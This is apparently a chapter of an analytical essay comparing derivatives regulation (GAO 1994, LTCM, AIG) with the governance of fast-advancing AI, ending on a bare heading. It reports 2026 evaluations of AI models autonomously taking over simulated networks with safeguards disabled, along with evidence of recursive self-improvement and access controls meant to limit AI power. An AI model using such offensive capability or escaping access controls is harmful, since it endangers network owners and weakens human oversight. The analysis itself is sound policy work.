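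Suppose the dealer sells the same protection on 100 builders and collects $10 million a year. Each contract is fairly priced whether the builders fail independently or together. If they fail independently, about one defaults in a typical year and the dealer roughly breaks even. If they all depend on the same housing market, the dealer may collect $10 million a year for decades and then owe $1 billion at once.

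Credit default swaps can also do damage that ordinary insurance usually cannot. A buyer doesn't need to have lent the builder anything, so ten speculators can buy protection on the same loan and multiply the cost of one default. The contract may require the dealer to hand over cash as security, called collateral, when the loan loses value or the dealer's own credit rating falls, so the dealer can run out of money before any borrower has defaulted.

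### The warning of 1994

By the end of 1992 derivatives had reached at least $12.1 trillion in notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. The amount at risk is far smaller, and a later estimate put the contracts' market value at about 3 percent of their notional value. Fifteen American dealers did much of the private trading, and they traded heavily with one another.

Charles Bowsher, who ran GAO, warned Congress in *Financial Derivatives* (1994) that the sudden failure of one large dealer could endanger the others and the whole financial system, and that taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. He also warned that insurance companies' derivatives affiliates had no federal oversight, even though insurers' derivatives business had doubled in two years. That is a good description of what went wrong at the insurer American International Group (AIG) fourteen years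 later. He cited some recent losses, including those of a German firm that had needed more than $2 billion in help from about 120 banks. But he mostly reasoned from how the dealers were connected, since no large dealer had yet brought down the others.

GAO asked Congress to put all the major dealers under federal supervision, but Congress did not. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), six large securities firms had adopted voluntary standards and, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", the matter had lost its urgency. Supervision meant to prevent a catastrophe thus seemed less urgent because none had happened yet. GAO had also asked regulators to keep a central record of how heavily each big dealer depended on particular trading partners. The agencies replied that they already shared information informally and that a central record would cost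 too much.

### The consultation of 1998

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges. In May 1998 her agency took the first step of ordinary regulatory deliberation by asking the public whether the exemptions it had granted to over-the-counter derivatives in 1993 still made sense. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) noted that the main interest-rate and currency contracts had grown by about 154 percent in two and a half years. The agency invited comments on capital, record-keeping and reporting, among other things, and promised that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

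The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected the same day. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned the CFTC's authority over the market. The three soon proposed a law to temporarily stop the CFTC from making new rules for that market.

*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* set out their reasons that July. One was a serious legal problem. If these contracts were really futures, and so under the CFTC's authority, courts might find some existing ones illegal and refuse to enforce them. Summers also said that dealers were starting to move business abroad. He argued that governments regulate financial products to protect small investors from fraud and to prevent market manipulation, and that neither reason seemed to apply to large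 institutions trading with each other. He saw "no clear evidence of a need" for more rules and said that those who wanted them had to prove the need.

Neither of Summers's reasons addressed the danger Bowsher had described, because a contract can be fair to both parties and still put others at risk. Summers did agree that someone should study whether derivatives could worsen a sudden market fall. The proposed law would have given that study to a working group that included the CFTC, but it would also have stopped the CFTC, the only agency considering rules, from acting on the findings.

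### Long-Term Capital Management

Within two months, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), one of the largest hedge funds, nearly collapsed. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions. LTCM's partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) put its ratio of assets to capital at 28 to 1, so a fall of less than 4 percent in the value of its assets could wipe out its capital. It also held derivatives with a notional value of about $1.4 trillion.

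In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts, and investors around the world rushed into safe assets. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. By late September it had lost almost 90 percent of the capital it had at the start of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together, and fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 percent of the fund.

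According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), LTCM was making much the same bet everywhere it traded, that the price gap between risky and safe assets would narrow. It had looked well diversified because it traded many assets in many countries, but the gap widened in all its markets at once.

Bank examiners had missed the danger because they concentrated on each bank's largest exposures, and LTCM was not among the largest at any firm. Most lenders also held collateral against what the fund currently owed them. If the fund had collapsed, individual firms might have lost only $300 million to $500 million, which GAO reported was too little to bankrupt the major creditors. So an examiner who judged that a particular bank could survive LTCM's failure was probably right. But the Federal Reserve feared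 that LTCM's more than 75 trading partners would all sell at once in markets that already had too few buyers.

Better checks on individual loans would still have helped. After LTCM nearly collapsed, regulators found that its lenders had broken their own credit standards, partly because the fund's partners impressed them. Days before officials visited the fund, Greenspan had told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money".

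### What the near-failure taught

Born told Congress on 1 October that the LTCM episode should be a "wakeup call" about the unknown risks of over-the-counter derivatives (CFTC, 1998). The Treasury began a study, but it also kept urging Congress to restrain the CFTC, arguing that legal certainty would make the financial system safer. Later that month, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules for the market.

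The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which included Born, recommended more disclosure, better risk management by lenders and wider powers to assess the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. It did not propose to regulate hedge funds directly. Lenders became more careful, and all the firms in an industry survey said they had less money at risk with hedge funds in mid-1999 than before the crisis. The Working Group expected this caution to fade, observing that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time".

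The rescue may also have been falsely reassuring. Private firms arranged it within days without public money, which suggested that the system could absorb a large failure. The rescue also drew attention to hedge funds, although GAO had found similar ratios of assets to capital at the big investment banks: 34 to 1 at Goldman Sachs, 30 to 1 at Merrill Lynch and 28 to 1 at Lehman Brothers. The SEC's reply that the securities firms' assets were less volatile was reasonable in 1999, but Lehman failed in 2008.

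### The law of 2000 and the rescue of AIG

In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from federal and state regulation. It also stopped state insurance regulators from overseeing AIG's credit default swaps, even though these resembled insurance policies, according to Insurance Journal (2011). AIG therefore did not have to set aside reserves for the protection it sold.

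AIG's financial products unit sold about $80 billion of protection on mortgage-backed bonds between March 2005 and autumn 2006, according to Kohlhagen (2010). House prices then fell, the bonds lost value and the buyers demanded collateral. According to an August 2008 assessment quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, AIG would face large further demands if rating agencies downgraded it. The agencies downgraded it in September, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to its rescue because officials feared that AIG's collapse would spread losses throughout the financial system.

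Regulators also lacked the central record that GAO had requested in 1994. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that a month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to learn what risks Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts created for others. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies to report all over-the-counter derivatives to data repositories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*.

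### How much derivatives mattered

The commission's majority called the 2000 law a key turning point and blamed derivatives for three kinds of damage. Credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities by appearing to insure them. Dealers used swaps to build "synthetic" securities, bets on existing mortgage securities, so one bad mortgage could cause losses several times over. AIG's debts and the many contracts that outsiders could not see made the panic worse. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC after the crisis, told the commission that derivatives had "played a central role".

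Three of the ten commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented over how much weight to give derivatives. Their *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* listed ten essential causes, starting with cheap credit and the housing bubble. They argued that derivatives unrelated to credit, such as interest-rate contracts, made no meaningful contribution to the crisis. They also argued that American deregulation could not be the main explanation, because banks had failed in Germany, Iceland, Spain and Britain too, some of them under stricter rules. Kohlhagen goes further and says credit default swaps played no role in causing the crisis.

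The dissenters usefully distinguish contagion, in which one firm's failure causes losses at firms that traded with it, from a common shock, in which unconnected firms fail together because they made the same bad bet. They think both happened in 2008. Derivatives clearly increased the fear of contagion, but many banks would have lost heavily on housing even without derivatives. Kohlhagen's view is hard to reconcile with AIG, which took on much of its housing risk by selling swaps.

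The dissent also shows how hard it would have been to write a good rule in 1998. The market figures the CFTC published that year covered interest-rate and currency contracts, which later did little harm. Someone studying the most common contracts could easily have concluded that they were safe. To prevent what happened at AIG, a regulator would have needed a rule about reserves or hidden connections that was general enough to cover new products too.

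### Why checking each firm was not enough

If ten firms each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the only danger is a single shock that would make all ten fail, the chance is 1 percent. The middle column of the table shows a mixed case, in which most failures are independent but there is a 0.1 percent chance of a shared shock each year.

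| In a given year | Independent failures | Mostly independent, with a rare shared shock | Shared shock only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular firm fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |

An examiner who studies each firm separately gets the same answer in all three cases. If the firms failed independently, a regulator would have a failure to study about once a decade. With only a shared shock, the regulator would wait a century on average, with no earlier failures to study as a warning, and the shock would then destroy every firm.

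The mixed case is probably closest to real finance. Single failures are almost as common as they would be if the firms were fully independent, so regulators have plenty of cases to study, but they can learn little from them about the shared weakness. The CFTC cited a count of 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives in the 1990s. Regulators could learn from such losses about mis-selling and about customers who did not understand what they had bought, but not about whether the largest dealers would fail together.

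Even a failure that shares its cause with a later crisis can look like an isolated case. Two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested heavily in mortgage securities collapsed in June 2007. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the funds seemed "relatively unique" when the Federal Reserve discussed the collapse, although many others had taken the same risks.

Regulators can look for shared weaknesses without waiting for a collapse. In a stress test, a central bank assumes a shock, such as a steep fall in house prices, and works out which banks would survive it. Central banks have relied on these tests much more since 2008. But someone has to think of the right shock, and LTCM's creditors used risk models based on smaller shocks than the one that came.

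### Small risks and the choice of what to count

The argument that many concrete decisions will come before transformative AI has five premises, one of which is that the evidence available at each decision will be good enough. LTCM casts doubt on that premise because there was fairly good evidence that each bank could survive the fund's failure, but nobody had assembled the evidence about what would happen if all the banks reacted together.

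AIG is weaker evidence against the argument, because institutions handled the individual decisions poorly. No insurance regulator checked whether AIG could pay what it had promised. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also rejected the excuse that regulators lacked power, since the Federal Reserve could have tightened mortgage lending standards and did not. Congress did consider the derivatives market as a whole in 2000, and chose to leave most of it unregulated. Better decisions at these same points might have prevented much of the damage.

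Good decisions can add up to a bad result. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh shows this with the precautionary principle, which roughly tells officials to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose a government considers 1,000 uses of AI, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Any one of them may seem worth the risk, especially if it improves medicine or public services, but together they carry a 9.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

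The principle is unclear on whether to judge each use separately or all uses together, and the two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Regulators can avoid this problem by limiting total risk and counting each new use towards the limit, much as the ozone treaty does with gases, but there is still no agreed way to measure AI risks so that they can be added up.

### Accumulative AI risk

Several small harms can also weaken a society until it cannot withstand a shock that it would once have survived. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, in which a very capable AI system abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative catastrophe would be just as final, but many smaller disruptions would lead up to it.

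Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made it hard to agree on basic facts, criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Each problem makes the others harder to fix, because people who distrust official information are less likely to cooperate in an emergency. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

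In this scenario there are many incidents, but none looks like a small version of the final collapse. Vredenburgh treats financial crises as the model for such risks. She points out that while banks were running down their reserves, a bank in trouble could still borrow from others. Its difficulties therefore did not lead to stricter rules, and each shock the system absorbed made it look sound.

The comparison with finance supports only part of Kasirzadeh's case. The 2008 crisis shows that hidden weaknesses can build up and then cause failures that spread quickly, but it did not cause a permanent collapse. Governments rescued banks and rewrote the rules, and economies recovered. For the accumulative hypothesis to be right about extinction or permanent decline, AI would have to wear down resilience faster than people could restore it, for a long time and in many places. Kasirzadeh allows for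 temporary recoveries but does not estimate where the point of no return lies.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about many of the same harms, including lost trust, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. If AI is a normal technology, they consider these harms more important than a sudden takeover. They think the harms arise when people and organisations use AI in ways that amplify existing weaknesses, and they consider them serious but not existential. Kasirzadeh thinks the same harms could combine into a catastrophe that ends civilisation.

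Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience as their main defence, whereas Kasirzadeh expects AI to erode it. Both could be right for a while, if governments strengthen some defences as others weaken. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions would have more time to make repairs, but this would help only if they used it. American regulators had fourteen years to act on Bowsher's warning about insurers' derivatives affiliates, yet AIG still needed a rescue.

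## Whether AI capability can outrun the regulator

Regulators were slow to act on asbestos and CFCs, but the hazards changed little while they deliberated. Chrysotile asbestos was the same mineral in 1999 as in 1931, and a molecule of CFC-12 does as much damage to ozone now as it did in 1974. Derivatives changed faster, and a rule written for the interest-rate contracts of 1998 might have missed the credit default swaps that brought down AIG. AI models change faster still. By the time a rule takes effect, companies may have replaced the model that prompted it several times. The argument that many concrete decisions will come first therefore depends on how large each advance in capability is and how quickly the next one follows.

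### Four kinds of jump

A "jump" in AI can refer to capability, test scores or real-world effects. A jump in capability means that a new model can do much more than the trend in earlier models predicted. A test score can jump even when ability has improved only gradually, because of how the test is marked. A jump in real-world effects is a sudden change outside the laboratory, such as in the number of break-ins or discoveries. It can happen without any new capability if a company cuts its prices or releases a model it had kept private. Even smooth growth can be too fast for an institution to respond to.

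The right response to a sudden jump depends on what jumped. If only a test score jumped, researchers need a better test. If capability jumped, the previous model's safety record is a poor guide to the new one, and someone has to test the new model before it gets access to anything important. If real-world harm jumped, defences urgently need strengthening. Smooth growth gives a regulator advance warning, but this helps only if the regulator can decide in time.

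Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that models did little better than chance on some tasks until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these leaps in scores came from strict marking rather than sudden gains in capability. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80 percent of the time scores 11 percent. At 90 percent per digit it scores 35 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 90 percent. If the marker gave credit for each correct digit, the same improvement would appear as a gradual rise from 80 to 99 percent.

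That dispute is over, but the same arithmetic applies to any task that fails if one step fails, including many cyberattacks. An intruder who gets through nine of ten barriers steals nothing, so gradual progress on each barrier can produce a sudden rise in successful attacks. A regulator who counts only successful attacks will see little of this progress until late.

### The missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument that people will not recognise the approach of very powerful AI. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

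Yudkowsky thinks that fear of looking foolish can keep people from leaving when they see smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that artificial general intelligence will have no such alarm, because every sign of its approach will be open to dispute.

He argues partly from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less about how close it is to succeeding. Researchers also tend to judge the future by how hard the work feels with today's tools, although the tools keep improving. Once a task is done,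 it can look easier than people had thought, as happened with chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One named a test of common sense on which the best programs scored 50 to 60 percent, and was confident that no program would score 80 or 90 percent in that time. Within months, a paper reported a score of about 70 percent.

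Recent forecasts have been no more accurate. In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year later, AI systems were solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One can dispute whether that counts as new science or as independent discovery, and Yudkowsky predicted this kind of argument.

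However, fire alarms work only because someone installs them and people practise leaving when they ring. Governments and companies can likewise agree in advance to take certain precautions when tests show that an AI system has a particular ability. People would still argue about whether the measure was right, but they could do so before anyone had a product to defend. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies most strongly to a regulator who waits for experts to agree.

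### The case for a gradual takeoff

The period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world is usually called "takeoff". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that takeoff will probably be gradual, by which he meant that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Christiano's main reason is that before anyone builds an AI system that can do something momentous, someone will build one that does it slightly less well. Many companies are competing to profit from AI, so they will put the weaker system to work, and it will already have large effects. He applies the same argument to AI research. Systems that are mediocre at improving AI should come before systems that are brilliant at it, and will already have sped up progress by the time those arrive.

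A common objection is that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans built civilisations. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build civilisations, so it could leave a large and easy gain untouched for a long time. AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook one.

Gradual takeoff in this sense would still be very fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever sustained. OSHA took about twice as long as that doubling, on average, to issue a significant safety standard. If Christiano is right, regulators will get plenty of warning signs but may not have time to respond in the usual way.

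Technology has occasionally jumped far ahead of its previous trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts, examined about 40 past trends and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a hundred years of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. AI Impacts looked mainly at trends in which somebody already suspected a jump, so these counts probably overstate how common jumps are, but they do show that a regulator cannot rule one out.

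### Hacking ability in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in hacking skill. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, checked this claim against the public evidence. It separately considered the two skills an attacker needs, which are finding a flaw in software and then writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

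Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The seven-month lead is a real jump in capability, though tiny compared with the century-long jumps that AI Impacts recorded. It is still substantial because AI now changes much more in a year than shipbuilding or explosives once did.

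The evidence on finding software flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. This was a jump in real-world effect, but Anthropic was giving selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

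Early users told reporters much the same. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one who said that Mythos found more than earlier models did and needed less detailed instructions. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stresses that people still had to direct the models and check their results. Both articles date from May, and the need for human direction shrank within months.

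The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks unaided. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such network, The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute retested a newer version in May, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute's December report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers a much harder network, Zero Energy, which went through a security review and has no deliberately planted way in.

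| Reported | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
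| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Complete takeovers are scored all-or-nothing, which makes progress look more sudden than it is. If all 32 steps in The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4 percent to finish 6 in 10. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of takeovers.

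The December result makes the jump in capability between two OpenAI models look more abrupt than it was. The earlier model failed every time and its successor never failed, which looks like the sharpest change of all. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, compares the same two models in finer detail. It reports that success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. Capability did jump, by something like a factor of two to four, but the December scoring turned that into a change from 0 to 100 percent.

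The owner of a network like Zero Energy would care most about the all-or-nothing result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Eight months earlier, the best model had finished a small, weakly defended network in fewer than a third of its attempts. OSHA's silica rule took about as long to move from the published proposal to the end of the public hearings.

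### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the most difficult level, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores rose very quickly, but two results fourteen months apart are not enough to tell whether the rise was sudden or steady. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is now so easy that it can no longer distinguish the best models or measure further progress.

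Open research problems have no such ceiling. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks unsolved problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been resolved by mathematicians and AI systems. It found that 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

This is the clearest jump in real-world effect in the 2026 evidence. By AI Impacts' method, it equals more than 34 years of progress at the earlier average rate, made in half a year. Ability may still have risen steadily, because a problem stays unsolved until a model can complete the whole proof, and many models reached that point at about the same time. Mathematics also lacks most of the obstacles that slow AI elsewhere, since a proof needs no factory, licence or patient, and a computer can often check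 it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect AI capability to grow faster, because each generation of AI could speed up work on the next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for it at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence is an index of many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to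 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A regulator who sees only released models could mistake a lasting acceleration in AI progress for a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. Including the models that Anthropic had kept internal makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

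In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster researchers must be improving their methods if AI progress has doubled in pace. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must account for the whole speedup. If methods previously supplied half of progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

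Finding better methods requires both research work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power then takes 4 to 9 times as much research work. She raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred that coding tools alone gave a factor of more than 2, because Anthropic was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had from 2021 to 2024. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

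If researchers really work ten times as fast but the pace of progress has only doubled, limited computing power is already holding them back a great deal. But Cotra argues that the process could compound, since better models would speed researchers up further, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's speed-up could also have happened without self-improvement. On a page of short comments called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and that AI was then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's speed-up was about the same size and came about a year later, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later. If so, progress could continue at the faster pace without accelerating further. METR's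 redacted evidence may count against this explanation, but the public evidence does not settle it.

Similar doubts apply to the figures OpenAI published in November. A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. The rate then changed abruptly, with no jump in loss itself, to about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

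gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane reason. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research paid off at once. In that case the rapid fall should slow down when the backlog runs out. Another year of data would help to decide, but if the new rate holds, that year will bring as large a fall in loss as seven years did before.

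Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss showed a break that two broad capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

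The experts with the best public data disagree about whether progress has accelerated once, is still accelerating, or has partly caught up after a delay. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. People can see the warning signs, which Yudkowsky compares to smoke, but they still disagree about whether there is a fire.

### Growth during a rulemaking

A regulator can know that delay is harmful without settling that argument. If a capability doubles every *D* months and a rule takes *T* months to write, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) in that time. The table applies this formula to a two-year rulemaking and to OSHA's fastest and average times for significant standards.

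| Time taken to make the rule | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months (OSHA's fastest) | 2.4-fold | 4.4-fold | 13-fold |
| 24 months | 4-fold | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 93 months (OSHA's average) | 215-fold | about 10,000-fold | about 10 million-fold |

The faster rates are based on METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. METR previously found that this length doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a 2026 update, the pace had risen to about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The commentary predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth would probably hit some limit before reaching 10 million-fold, and a model that can handle tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous.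 Even so, trials of the model that officials studied at the start would be weak evidence about the one on sale at the end.

The formula also gives a deadline. If officials want the models in use to be no more than four times as capable as the ones they studied, they have to finish the rule within two doublings. They would have two years if capability doubles yearly, but eight months if it doubles every four months, which is less time than any of the OSHA standards in GAO's study took.

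Acceleration makes this worse and is hard to spot early. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After a year, capability has grown about 10-fold, compared with 8-fold at a constant rate, a difference that noisy test scores could easily hide. After two years it has grown about 415-fold instead of 64-fold, without any sudden jump. Mathematically, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, although in practice something would stop it first.

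*AI 2027* describes this kind of growth. In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project says that its forecast contains no discontinuities, although it expected self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. The reply compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which rises only slightly from one millimetre to the next, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Showing that AI progress is continuous therefore does not refute the forecast.

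### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different answer in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and that methods may sometimes improve suddenly. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable system has little power if people deny it access to money, machinery and other computers, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of their effort into controlling that access. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

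They add that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests legal knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work requires judgement that has no answer key. In their view, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles real professional work. This is a good reason not to read the table above as a forecast of AI's effect on the economy.

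AI companies' revenue growth has also sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, without either company having to grow faster than before.

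Outside bottlenecks give more protection in some activities than in others. A new drug has to go through trials in people, and even the most capable model cannot make a cancer that takes forty years to develop appear sooner. Mathematics had few such obstacles, and many results came quickly. AI research lies somewhere between, because companies can buy the computing power for experiments only so quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust.

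With hacking, slow adoption can work against safety. An attacker learns within minutes whether an exploit works and needs nobody's permission to try again, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos become widely available, companies will have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor count on hospitals and government offices being slow to adopt risky uses of AI, but these institutions are also slow to install fixes.

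## Decisions taken inside AI companies

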